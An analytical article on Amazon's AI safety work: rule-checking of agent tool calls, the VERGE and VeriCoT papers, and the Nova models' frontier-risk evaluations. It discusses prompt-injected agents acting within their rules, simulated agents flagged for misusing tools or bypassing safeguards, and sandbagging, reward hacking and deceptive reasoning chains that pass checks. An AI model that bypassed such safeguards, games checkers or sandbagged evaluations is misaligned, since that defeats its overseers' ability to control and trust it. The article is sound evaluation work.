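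Strands Box provides some of the memory that such rules need. *AWS Introduces Strands Decider 2B and Strands Box for AI Agent Development* (InfoQ, 2026) describes it as an open-source sandbox for controlling what agents execute. Zorz (2026), in *Strands Box*, reports that it checks an agent's past actions before letting it run a command or code, or call another system. According to Maldonado (2026), in *Strands Box, software abierto que aísla agentes de IA*, it was still a developer preview in October 2026 and combined macOS's built-in isolation with a policy system called Dogwood. A rule that takes history into account could block the second $450 refund. But one agent's history would not include refunds issued by other agents or staff, so a per-customer limit would still depend on the payment records.

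### Checking every sequence of calls

Greenlight is also meant to check sequences of tool calls before an agent starts work. Computertrends reports that it searches combinations of possible calls and returns a counterexample if a combination breaks a rule. If the company had stated that no customer may receive $500 or more in total, and the model tracked totals, this search should return the two refunds of $450. The search would find no counterexample if the company had stated only the limit on each call.

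Lichtenberg reports that Bice compares an airline's rule that no passenger may be left stranded to the chess rule that a player may not leave the king open to capture. The agent's moves are to cancel, refund or change a ticket. The solver considers every possible move, and the proof is that "there's no counter example."

The comparison works well for the search but less well for the model. The rules of chess determine everything that can happen on the board, but an airline's agent also depends on events outside its control. It might cancel a passenger's ticket to move her to a later flight, then find that somebody else has taken the last seat. If the model assumes that rebooking always succeeds, the solver will prove that nobody can be stranded, even though this passenger would be. A better model would allow rebooking to fail, and the solver would then return this sequence as a counterexample.

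The airline could respond with a rule that the agent may cancel a ticket only after it has booked a replacement. The check therefore needs a record of what the agent has done. The rule works because it turns an obligation to help the passenger into a ban on cancelling too early, which a check on tool calls can enforce. But the check can't make the agent act. If a storm cancels the flight and the agent does nothing, the passenger is stranded and there is no tool call to block.

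### What the inputs leave out

Even without the run-time translation, the values in a tool call may not mean what the rule's author assumed. If the refund tool has a separate input for currency, the rule `amount < 500` allows a refund of £450, which is well over $500 at recent exchange rates. The arithmetic is correct, but the rule compares pounds with dollars. A similar mistake could occur with a tool that takes amounts in cents, but the rule would then block nearly every refund, so somebody would soon notice.

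A call can also satisfy every rule and still be the wrong thing to do. The agent may refund $450 to the wrong customer or believe a false story about a broken kettle. An attacker who injects a prompt can't raise the limit, because the agent has no access to the rules, but he can tell the agent to send him $450. The check makes the damage smaller and more predictable. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* quotes AWS as claiming that the "accuracy" Greenlight gives agents makes them trustworthy even for high-stakes tasks, but blocking forbidden refunds does not make the permitted ones accurate.

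Some inputs are free text. An agent that answers customers by email might call `sendEmail(to, body)`. A rule can easily restrict the recipient, but a rule against promising refunds above $500 concerns the meaning of the body, and checking it would again require translation. Similarly, if a tool runs any command the agent writes, the input is code whose effects may be hard to predict. A sandbox helps because it can restrict which files and network addresses the code reaches without anyone having to work out what the code is for.

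The check also doesn't cover what the agent tells the customer. After the engine blocks a refund, the agent could still say that the money is on its way. To catch this, a company would need to check the agent's messages as well as its calls, which would bring back all the translation problems from the last section.

### How errors add up over 1,000 steps

In Garman's example of an agent with a 0.1% error rate, the 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368) depends heavily on the errors being independent. An agent's errors probably cluster, because some tasks are confusing throughout and others are routine. Suppose 5% of tasks are confusing and have an error rate of 2% per step, while the agent never errs on the rest. The average error rate is still 0.1% per step (5% × 2%), but about 95% of tasks finish without an error, instead of 37%. In principle, the same average could give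 any success rate from 0%, if every task contains exactly one error, to 99.9%, if all the errors fall in one task out of 1,000.

A single error need not ruin the task either, because agents can often recover, for example by repeating a search that returned nothing. But some steps, such as payments, are irreversible, and Garman was talking about high-stakes work of that kind.

Bice made a similar point in Computertrends with a calculation that does not assume errors are independent, since clustering does not change their average number. He imagines an airline making 100,000 booking changes a day and getting 1% wrong, which could strand 1,000 passengers. At 99.9% accuracy, which Bice also considers too low for demanding tasks, the airline would still strand about 100 people a day.

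Greenlight can prevent only errors that break a rule. If half of the agent's errors broke a rule, and Greenlight blocked all of them, the remaining error rate would fall to 0.05% per step. If errors are independent, the chance of 1,000 steps without one would rise from 37% to about 61%. This is a generous estimate of the agent's chance of finishing its task, because a blocked call may leave the task unfinished.

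The rules can contain errors too, and unlike an agent's random slips, these errors are systematic. If a rule limits each call when it should limit each customer, Greenlight will enforce the wrong limit every time. The error is therefore easier to correct once somebody finds it, but until then it can affect thousands of customers in the same way.

### What AWS says the proof covers

According to ITWeb, Garman claimed in the same keynote that the logic proves there is no "way an agent can break a specified rule". This is close to correct if "rule" means the formula. If every call passes through the check, and the check works as designed, the agent cannot make a call that the formula forbids. But most listeners would probably take "rule" to mean the sentence in the handbook, and the refund example shows how an agent can break that rule while obeying its formula.

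Bice told Computertrends that a proof covers only what a company has specified and modelled. That caveat applies to both gaps, because the policies left out the limit per customer and the model of the system left out the full flight. He also called Greenlight one tool in a toolbox and said there was no miracle solution for AI safety. He was less careful when he told Lichtenberg that the technology could "mathematically prove that an agent would behave a particular way", which goes further than a proof about blocked calls. The language model inside the agent can still propose anything, and the proof covers what happens to its proposals.

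How well Greenlight works in practice is harder to judge, because Help Net Security and Computertrends describe its design in detail but report no error rates. For Automated Reasoning checks, An and colleagues at least published a benchmark that others can criticise. In a comparable test of Greenlight, people would judge how many of the rules it drafts from real company documents match what the company meant. The test would also count the legitimate calls that the approved rules block and the harmful sequences that they allow. Enforcing rules quickly and consistently is probably the easy part, and testing only that would provide little evidence that the rules are right.

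Customers have not supplied much evidence yet either. The 16 companies on AWS's list, as reported by ITWeb, are "looking to use" Greenlight. Delta Air Lines plans to use it to verify that its agents follow airline policies. LoanLogics, which sells software for auditing mortgages, wants to check its agents against thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks, and to record the reasons for each decision. That would be a demanding test, because policies from so many sources are likely to conflict. Help Net Security reports that Datadog, ServiceNow, Accenture and Salesforce are building the service into their own products or plan to. These are all plans or work in progress, and none describes an agent that has run unsupervised under Greenlight's rules.

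The press release announcing AgentCore Policy in December 2025 listed 16 organisations, including Thomson Reuters, Workday and the PGA Tour, that trusted AgentCore to bring their agents into production. AgentCore is Amazon's platform for running agents, and Policy was a new feature of it, so the list does not show that any of these organisations had used Policy.

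## What has Amazon's automated reasoning group published about language models?

Automated Reasoning checks depend on a policy model that people can correct before anyone asks the chatbot a question. Two papers by AWS researchers deal with text without prepared rules. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) has a language model revise its answer until a solver finds it consistent with the information in the question. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) checks the reasoning a model writes to reach an answer. In both systems, a language model writes the premises as well as the claims, so nobody has a chance to catch a mistranslated rule before the solver uses it.

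The papers list their authors' employer as Amazon Web Services (AWS) without naming a team. But all four of VERGE's AWS authors also worked on An and colleagues' paper about Automated Reasoning checks, and three of them worked on VeriCoT, so it seems fair to treat the papers as one group's work. The first author of each paper was a university researcher interning at AWS.

### Revising an answer until it is consistent

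Singh and colleagues illustrate VERGE with a puzzle from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Six of eight students will give reports over three days, one each morning and one each afternoon. Olivia and Robert can't report in the afternoon. The task is to work out who could give the three morning reports if Kyle and Lenore don't report at all.

The language model answered "Robert, George and Helen." The solver found no problem with any of these placements individually. But with Kyle and Lenore out, everyone else must report, so Olivia would have to take an afternoon. VERGE passes this conflict back to the model, which tries again. Only one of the options puts both Olivia and Robert in the morning.

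In each round, the model breaks its answer into single claims and sorts them by type. Claims about logic, arithmetic or the order of events go to the solver. Vague, probabilistic and common-sense claims go to five language model judges, because a solver can do little with claims such as "the painting is beautiful". The researchers tested the sorting on 54 claims, including traps such as "the team gave 110% effort", and it was correct for 94% of them.

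If some claims can't all be true together, VERGE chooses which to drop. It goes through the claims from highest to lowest confidence and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. For 20 claims this takes 20 calls to the solver, while trying every combination would take about a million. However, if a wrong claim has high confidence, VERGE may keep it and drop a correct one.

VERGE then scores the answer. A proved claim earns 1, a claim the judges support earns 0.9, a claim that is merely possible earns 0.7, and a contradicted claim earns 0. The total falls if the scores vary widely:

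score = mean × max(0.5, 1 − standard deviation ÷ (mean + 0.01))

VERGE accepts an answer if it scores at least 0.75 and the claims VERGE hasn't already marked as contradicted can all be true together. After three rounds, it returns the best answer so far, even if none has passed.

An answer can pass without any proof, since it scores 0.9 if the judges support every claim. A long answer can also pass with a claim that the solver has refuted. By the published formula, 22 proved claims and one contradicted claim score just over 0.75, and the consistency check excludes the contradicted claim. Singh and colleagues warn that the label "verified" may give users false confidence.

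### How much VERGE improves answers

The table shows the share of questions that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered correctly. In the "revises its own answer" column, the model criticised and rewrote its answer three times without outside help. In the "VERGE without the solver" column, every claim went to the judges.

| Test | Model alone | Revises its own answer | VERGE without the solver | VERGE |
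|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic problems written by experts) | 32.0% | 42.9% | 80.8% | 84.7% |
| ProofWriter (artificial logic problems) | 52.4% | 67.2% | 75.8% | 89.9% |
| ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) | 84.0% | 72.2% | 70.2% | 91.0% |
| AR-LSAT (law-school exam puzzles) | 87.8% | 84.8% | 84.6% | 91.7% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed reasoning) | 38.4% | 37.4% | 41.7% | 58.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.2% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 30.5% |

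The largest gain, on FOLIO, is the least convincing. FOLIO questions have three possible answers, so the model's baseline score of 32.0% is no better than guessing, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored 40.4%. Something may have gone wrong in the baseline test. Most of the improvement also appears without the solver, perhaps partly because the judges were copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 70.4% on FOLIO by itself.

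The comparison with and without the solver is more informative. Accuracy on the six tests averaged about 61% without the solver and 74% with it. This is better evidence for the solver than An and colleagues' experiment with extracted rules, in which a language model judge did about as well as Amazon's full system. These puzzles are harder, and their constraints interact in ways that a judge can easily miss.

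Most of the solver's benefit came from its explanations. When VERGE reported only that the model's answer contained a contradiction, average accuracy was 63%, barely above the result with no solver. Naming the conflicting claims raised it to 67%, and the full system, which also proposes what to change, reached 74%. Singh and colleagues found that when the model criticised itself without such feedback, accuracy fell over repeated rounds in 85.2% of trials, while VERGE kept improving over ten rounds.

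The results for GPT-OSS-20B are harder to explain. Only about 30% of its formulas were valid code, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the solver was then doing little more than checking syntax. Yet with VERGE this model scored 89.2% on FOLIO, higher than the larger GPT-OSS model. The judges and the extra attempts probably account for much of that score.

VERGE scored lower on ProofWriter than Proof of Thought, an older solver-based method that turns the whole problem into one program and scored 98.4%. VERGE is also slow, taking 15 to 30 seconds per round for answers with more than 20 claims.

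These figures measure how often the final answer is right, but not how often an answer that VERGE accepts is wrong, which someone relying on the word "verified" would need to know.

### Checking the reasoning behind an answer

Language models often do better if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. The chain can contain mistakes even when the final answer is correct. VeriCoT translates each step into logic and uses a solver to check whether it follows from what has already been established.

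In an example from Feng and colleagues, a child qualifies for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie, born in 2005, lives with his parent Bob. Does he qualify in 2023? The model's second step is that Charlie is at most 18 that year. This doesn't follow from his year of birth until somebody supplies a rule about ages, so VeriCoT asks a language model for a missing premise. It proposes:

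age ≤ current year − year of birth

The solver confirms that the premise is consistent with everything so far and that the step now follows. It then verifies the later steps, using the benefit rule from the source document. If VeriCoT finds no premise that would support a step, it reports the step as ungrounded. It reports a contradiction if a step conflicts with what it has already accepted.

If the model had generated "at most 15", VeriCoT would have reported the step as ungrounded under Feng and colleagues' own definitions, not as a contradiction, as they write. Someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15, so the solver would find no conflict. A contradiction would need the further premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth, minus one. The mistake makes little difference here because the step fails either way, but it shows how easily even specialists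 can misjudge what a formula rules out.

Nearly every successful check depended on these added premises. Without them, the share of chains that passed fell from 45.2% to 3.3% on ProofWriter and from 15.2% to 0.6% on SARA, a set of tax-law questions. The language model looks for premises that would make the step valid, so it could easily invent an unsupported one. In an optional second check, language models judge whether each premise is acceptable. On the tax questions, they rejected about one in six common-sense premises.

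Feng and colleagues describe a passed check as a strong predictor of a correct answer. Their figures for chains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote support this much better on ProofWriter than on the other two tests. The last column of the table follows from the pass rates and the model's overall accuracy.

| Test | Chains that passed | Correct answers when the chain passed | Correct answers when it failed |
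|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 60.8% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 78.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80.5% |

On the biomedical questions, knowing that a chain had passed would give a reader little more reason to trust the answer. Its reasoning might still be better, but a correct final answer is only indirect evidence of that.

The researchers also told the model what was wrong with each failed chain and let it try again. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose to 60.1%, but the share of correct answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%. Since VeriCoT sent back only the failed chains, the counts can be used to compare the two groups that passed. An estimated 78% of the chains that passed after revision had correct answers, compared with 94% of those that passed the first time. Answers that pass after revision may also be less reliable in Amazon's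 rewriting loop for chatbots, though on the tax and biomedical questions the revised chains were about as reliable as the originals.

### Using the checker to train a model

Amazon's products leave the language model unchanged, but Feng and colleagues trained one, Alibaba's small open model Qwen2.5-7B, on about 1,200 chains of thought that had passed VeriCoT. Its accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 47.5% to 51.1%, while training on randomly chosen chains left it at 47.3%. On BioASQ it rose from 77.4% to 79.7%, compared with 78.5% for random chains. VeriCoT seems to have selected better training examples without needing the correct answers.

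Next they used about 900 pairs of chains, each with one that passed and one that failed, to teach the model to prefer the passing kind. This raised the pass rate on both tests by about four points but hardly changed accuracy. In a very short trial of reinforcement learning, adding VeriCoT's verdict to a reward for correct answers raised accuracy by about one point. More chains passed, but a slightly smaller share of those had correct answers (84.2% instead of 86.5% on ProofWriter). The drop is small and may be noise, but it would also be expected if the model were learning to satisfy the checker, for example by writing steps that are easy to translate.

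### Translating without a reviewer

Like Automated Reasoning checks, VERGE compares three translations of each claim, but it needs only two of them to agree. VeriCoT extends its vocabulary when a step mentions something new, and stops after three failed attempts.

VERGE can request a replacement for a formula it flags as unreliable, but the replacement must entail the original. This rule stops the model from weakening a claim to make it easy to prove, but also prevents it from loosening a formula that was too strict to begin with. If the model has translated "most employees" as "all employees", for example, no permitted revision will correct the mistake.

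The opening illustration in Singh and colleagues' paper contains a mistranslation of its own. The question states that all cats are mammals and that Felix is a cat, then asks whether Felix is a mammal and whether he barks. After revision, the model answers that Felix is a mammal but that "we cannot conclude that Felix barks". The formula for the second part is:

(assert (not (Barks Felix)))

This means that Felix doesn't bark, a different claim that the premises don't support. The illustration gives the answer a perfect score of 1.0. Under the scoring rule, one proved claim and one merely possible claim would score about 0.70, and VERGE would reject the answer. Nobody seems to have noticed that the illustration's formula and its English disagree, though the illustration is presumably a simplification and not the output of a real run.

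VERGE also translates formulas back into English to compare them with the original. Clark and Katz, who discuss VERGE and VeriCoT as related work, point out that this comparison can miss a systematic error that occurs in both translations. Singh and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk of "verified hallucinations", where the solver correctly proves a mistranslated claim.

### Proofs and code

Formal proofs suit language models in one respect, because a program such as Lean can check them mechanically. If a model writes a bad proof, Lean rejects it and only time is lost. A person still has to check that the theorem states what they wanted to prove. Lean's founder, Leo de Moura, works at Amazon. Cook told Werner that language models have made tools like Lean vastly easier to use, partly because developers usually train the models on the tools' output. He also mentioned work on combining models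 with formal tools in Nova and in Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, but gave no results for either.

Code that a model has rewritten is often easier to check than an answer in English. If an agent speeds up an encryption routine, the old routine can serve as the specification, so nobody has to translate a document into one. The task is then to prove that the new routine gives the same output as the old one for every input. New features have no earlier version to compare against, so someone first has to describe what they should do. According to Cook, AWS already has formal tools in place for its most critical security code and can apply them to the changes that agents make. Its security team has also introduced an analysis of how data moves through whole services, to establish rules such as "credentials are never logged".

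On 30 November 2026 AWS announced Project Code Confidence, or Project C2, a service that looks for bugs in existing software. CNA's *Amazon's AWS unveils new software bugfinder at annual conference* reports that a developer supplies a link to the code and a sentence or two about the kind of bug to look for. That description presumably has to be translated into a precise property, but a mistake is easier to detect here because a developer can often run the program to check whether a reported bug is real. If the service finds no bugs, that proves nothing unless it has covered every case of a well-defined property.

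AWS says that C2 has found around 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, including some that language models miss. The projects' code is public, so outsiders could check the claim if they knew which bugs AWS meant. By 4 December AWS did not appear to have published a list of the bugs or a paper on the method, and it was still limiting access to the service. There are good reasons to withhold details of security holes until they are fixed, but AWS could still release totals, such as how many reports the projects' maintainers had accepted and rejected.

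The security company Trail of Bits does this for its own AI-assisted search of 70 open-source codebases. Its public dashboard shows 2,036 potential bugs. Maintainers have merged fixes for 466 of them, and fixes for 213 are awaiting a decision. The total includes reports closed on first review, so it isn't a count of real bugs. AWS's count of 800 may be stricter or looser.

### What the group publishes and what others can check

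VeriCoT appeared at ICLR, a leading peer-reviewed machine learning conference, and VERGE came out as a preprint in January 2026. Neither paper presents its system as part of a product. Both use public test sets, but neither appears to come with released code. Singh and colleagues do print VERGE's main prompts and settings, so another group could try to reproduce it. An and colleagues' paper, which does describe a product, relies on an altered dataset that isn't public. The Cedar language is much more open, since anyone can inspect its source code.

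An Amazon job advertisement in automated reasoning lists papers at leading venues, patents and open-source contributions among the duties, along with turning research into a working product. Another Amazon advertisement names AI safety as an application of automated reasoning, alongside cryptography and drone safety. However, neither VERGE nor VeriCoT investigates a model's goals or whether it would deceive its users. VeriCoT comes closest because it examines a model's stated reasoning, but a dishonest model could write a chain of reasoning that passes every check and still have other reasons for its answer.

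Amazon also funds research outside the company. Amazon Science's *Fall 2025 Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* describes grants for work on securing AI agents and detecting attacks against them, with support from a team at AWS's threat-detection service. An earlier award gave the researchers behind *ProofCoder* (2026), a study of automated software verification, access to the language models they used in their experiments.

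## What do Amazon's reports on its Nova models say about safety?

Amazon also trains its own language models. It introduced the first Nova models in December 2024 and added Ergo, a larger model that anyone can download, in December 2026. Two papers give most of the published evidence on whether the Nova models are dangerous. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of what was then Amazon's most capable model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a model from the next generation. All the researchers worked on Amazon's responsible AI team. Their evidence consists of benchmark scores, experiments with people and expert judgement, and neither paper contains a proof about a model.

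### Three thresholds

In both papers, Amazon evaluates a model against its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which it published at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The framework contains Amazon's promise not to release a model that reaches any of three "critical capability thresholds" unless it has appropriate safeguards.

| Area | A model reaches the threshold if it could |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | give expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon |
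| Offensive cyber operations | let a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, find new high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Automated AI research and development | replace human researchers and fully automate the creation and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks |

For weapons and hacking, the framework counts only "material uplift", which means help beyond what people can already get from public research and tools such as internet search.

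The thresholds contain no numbers, so a reader can't tell from a benchmark score whether a model has crossed one. They are also high. The CBRN threshold, as worded, concerns people without expertise, so a model that made trained chemists much better at producing nerve agents would not reach it. The third threshold requires full automation of AI research, which excludes a model that did 95% of the work.

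Amazon tests its models during training and before release. It first runs a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the most a model can do. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and runs a second evaluation to see whether they work. If they don't, Amazon doesn't release the model until it has found better safeguards.

The team that runs the tests reports any model that exceeds a threshold to the company's lawyers, its chief security officer and the senior vice president in charge of developing the model. Amazon's senior leaders then approve the safeguards and decide whether to release the model, and no outside body has a vote.

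The framework forbids only deployment. This is a weakness in the case of automated research, because a model that could do the work of Amazon's researchers would probably be most useful, and perhaps most dangerous, inside Amazon before its release to customers.

Capability thresholds of this kind are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts Amazon among twelve companies that have published such a policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, commented on Amazon's framework while the company was developing it and later reviewed both Nova models. Amazon committed to revisiting the framework at least once a year, but in January 2026 Krishna and colleagues still cited the original version.

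### Safety training and filters

Amazon first looks for material in the training data that could lead to unsafe behaviour and redacts it. It then fine-tunes the model on examples of the answers it wants, and adjusts it further using people's feedback on the model's answers. Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI* describes the same two training methods for the first Nova models and cites the technical report on those models, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), for details. According to AWS's *Responsible use*, the aim is to bring the models into line with the company's acceptable use policy.

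Separate filters block or rewrite harmful prompts before they reach the model and harmful answers before they reach the user. Amazon can update these filters quickly when someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safety training. Amazon also says it trains its models to resist customers' attempts to undo the safety training through fine-tuning.

Red teams, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour, test the result. Amazon uses its own experts, outside firms and academics for this.

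### What Nova Premier knew about biology

The CBRN evaluation began with published benchmarks. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing would score about 25%. ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench test whether a model can correct mistakes planted in laboratory procedures, and the Virology Capabilities Test measures whether it can troubleshoot difficult experiments with viruses. The table combines the scores from the two papers. The figures for Nova 2.0 Lite are the best from its three reasoning settings.

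| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Premier improved on Nova Pro mainly in practical laboratory work. The 2025 paper gives no scores for other companies' models. Its evidence that Premier is typical is that leading models' scores on hazardous knowledge range from 40% to 90%, which is wide enough to include almost any of them.

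The virology scores appeared only in the 2026 paper, six months after Amazon had declared Premier safe. Both Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite scored higher than expert virologists, who average 22.1% on this test even with internet access. Krishna and colleagues cite the experts' average to show how difficult the test is, but don't say that both models exceeded it. Troubleshooting an experiment on paper is far from making a weapon, but it is the kind of help that a person without laboratory experience would need.

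An outside evaluator, Nemesys Insights, then gave Premier 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts "blind-scored" each answer, presumably without knowing each other's scores or which model had written it. Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected 18%, and directly answered the other 65% (78 prompts). The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts the model definitely should not respond to.

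Krishna and colleagues report this as a false-negative rate of 61%, which implies that about 72 of the 120 prompts carried the experts' warning. If so, Premier directly answered 61% of the prompts it should have refused and 71% of the others (34 of 48), so its refusals had little to do with what the experts considered dangerous.

The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Premier "routinely displayed an emergent capability that is necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. Amazon concluded that the model was safe for public release, which is compatible with Nemesys's conclusion because the paper uses "safe" to mean below the three thresholds. Most people probably wouldn't call a model safe if it had answered 44 questions of this kind.

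The framework defines an uplift study as a controlled trial that compares people who have access to a model with people who don't. The paper's abstract mentions uplift studies, but in the experiment it describes, experts graded a model's answers, with no such comparison. The experiment covered only biology, and the paper gives no separate results for nuclear and radiological weapons.

### Could Premier not hack, or would it not?

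For the cyber threshold, Amazon used cybersecurity questions and 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player finds a hidden string by breaking into a program or decoding a file. Premier did better than Nova Pro on the questions but no better on the challenges. The paper gives these scores only in a chart.

Krishna and colleagues present this gap between knowledge and practice as reassuring, but the test may understate what the model can do. In one challenge, content filters stopped the model before it could finish its exploit. In several others, it planned an attack correctly and then didn't carry it out, which Krishna and colleagues attribute to safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If they are right, someone who found a jailbreak could get more out of the model. Evaluations under the framework are meant to find the outer limits of a model's capabilities, which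 a test with the filters switched on can't do. But the model may have been unable to finish the attacks, in which case the low scores are more reassuring. The paper doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

Amazon's internal security teams also tried to get Premier to help write malware that would escape detection. In a second exercise, they gave it old versions of open-source projects, containing known flaws that developers had since fixed, to see whether it would find the flaws. The teams concluded that its guardrails were good and that it met the requirements. The paper doesn't report how many attempts they made or how many succeeded, and it names no outside evaluator for this area.

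### Research tasks and simulated agents

The third threshold, automated research, required longer tests. RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks that an AI agent works on alone. In one task, the agent had to repair a language model with a corrupted component. Premier worked out the damaged model's dimensions from a series of error messages, but then submitted a file that crashed the scoring program.

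In another task, the agent had to build a working language model from a short list of permitted operations. Krishna and colleagues report that Premier's version ran reliably with a loss of about 7.84. Loss measures how badly a model predicts missing text. If the loss was calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the model typically gave the right word a probability of about one in 2,500. METR reviewed transcripts of six tasks and found that every solution either did not work or fell well short of the reference solution. The paper gives no overall RE-Bench score for Premier.

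Amazon also ran simulations in which several copies of a model worked together or competed on a research goal. A separate AI agent generated the scenarios, and language model judges checked for unsafe behaviour such as misusing tools or bypassing safeguards. Each model went through 100 rounds.

| | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| Agents whose behaviour the judges flagged | 17.4% | 32.2% |
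| Scenarios with at least one flag | 33% | 56% |

A difference of 23 scenarios in 100 is unlikely to be due to chance. Krishna and colleagues suggest that Premier is capable of more complex behaviour and so gives the judges more to flag. That may be true, but the result would look the same if a more capable model overstepped its limits more often. They add that nothing the agents did crossed a critical threshold. This was almost certain from the start, since the thresholds concern building weapons, exploiting new vulnerabilities and automating research, and an agent can disregard a safeguard without doing any of these.

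METR also read logs from the simulations and found no early signs of sabotage, strategic deception or reward hacking (gaming a score instead of doing the task). However, it noted that Amazon's filters had been running, and recommended repeating some of the tests without them to rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. The sample was small, and even if METR had read the logs of all 100 rounds, finding no deception would be consistent with deception in up to about 3% of similar scenarios.

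This review is the only search for deception in either paper. Neither paper describes an attempt to find out what goals a model has.

### Nova 2.0 Lite and the radiological finding

Amazon released Nova 2.0 Lite on 2 December 2025 and published an evaluation of it the following month. Amazon describes Nova 2 as a family of four models. This evaluation covers only Lite, but Krishna and colleagues promise further papers as the others become generally available. They also treat their results as indicative of Nova Act, a product that operates web browsers, because it runs on a customised version of Lite. Customisation can change how a model behaves, so the results are weaker evidence about Nova Act than about Lite.

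In the Premier paper, Amazon promised that its studies would become more rigorous. The next study was larger, with nearly 800 participants recruited by Nemesys, which judged Lite to be below the CBRN threshold overall. But Nemesys found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological part, where the model improved the scientific and technical side of attack planning. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for radiological topics.

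This is the most informative safety finding in the two papers, because it concerns what people could do with the model's help and because Amazon acted on it. But Krishna and colleagues give it only one paragraph. They don't report how large the effect was, what the participants had to do, how many of them worked without the model, or whether the new filters removed the uplift. They conclude that Lite does not enable "material uplift for weaponization". That could still be true if better planning would not be enough for a non-expert to build and use a radiological device, but they don't explain how much uplift they would count as material.

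In the cyber tests, Lite improved on Nova Pro by 7.5%, apparently meaning percentage points, which is three more of the 40 challenges. The improvement was mostly in the easy ones, and the model often depended on hints. Testers also tested the model on Hack The Box, a training platform with realistic company networks, first alone, then with extra information, and finally with a person helping. They saw a marginal improvement in cloud security and judged the model below the threshold.

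At one point the paper describes that threshold as helping "a non-expert" find and exploit vulnerabilities, although the framework refers to a moderately skilled person, as does the paper elsewhere. The difference matters because a model could greatly help a computer science student, and so cross the framework's threshold, while being useless to a beginner.

Krishna and colleagues also tend to describe failures as good behaviour. In one challenge, Lite gave the length of a stored value as 4 bytes instead of 8, and so never found the hidden string. They write that it "avoided completing the final flag extraction step", and conclude from a series of such results that the model's capabilities "naturally align" with education and defence. But the wrong byte count was a mistake, which the next model may not make.

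METR had a smaller role in the second evaluation. It worked mainly from RE-Bench transcripts and benchmark scores supplied by Amazon, and concluded that Lite does not cross the threshold for automated research. Amazon gave it further information to help rule out a serious underestimate of the model's abilities. METR also learned the maximum time Amazon had used the model internally before releasing it, which is relevant because the framework does not address internal use.

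According to the paper's introduction, external reviewers "concur that the model is safe for public release". METR's printed statement is narrower and covers only one of the three thresholds.

### Did Amazon disclose more or less over time?

Amazon disclosed more in some respects and less in others.

| | Nova Premier (July 2025) | Nova 2.0 Lite (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN benchmarks with stated scores | 4 | 5 |
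| Study by Nemesys | 120 prompts, biology only, with detailed results | Nearly 800 participants, all four kinds of weapon, conclusions only |
| Practical hacking tests | Capture-the-flag challenges and internal red-teaming | The same challenges and Hack The Box, with the testing set-up described |
| Simulations with several agents | 100 rounds, with the share flagged | No results |
| METR's review | Research transcripts and simulation logs, including a search for deception | Research transcripts and benchmark scores |
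| METR's conclusion | Summarised by Amazon | Printed in METR's own words |

The loss of the simulation results is unfortunate because they were the only figures on how the models behave as agents. The share of flagged behaviour had nearly doubled from Nova Pro to Premier. The introduction to the 2026 paper still lists "multi-agent stress tests" among its methods, but without the results readers can't tell whether the increase continued.

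Outsiders could rerun the public benchmarks on either model, but not the Nemesys studies, the internal hacking tests or the simulations, because the papers don't include the prompts or scenarios. The 2026 paper also doesn't make clear when the filters were on.

Outside organisations have scored Amazon's disclosure about training data. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* credits the company with stating how it acquires its data, and AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) assesses Amazon's public summary of the data behind that model. These assessments can help readers learn what went into a model, but they don't fill the gaps in the safety results.

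Amazon released few new models for much of 2026. Peter DeSantis, who leads the company's work on artificial general intelligence, said this was because Amazon "needed some time to retool" (Moore, 2026, *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*).

### Ergo and open weights

Amazon announced Ergo on 1 December 2026. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produces, and run it on their own computers. According to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026), Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and Amazon designed it for software development and agents. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on Amazon's own software engineering test but scored below GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

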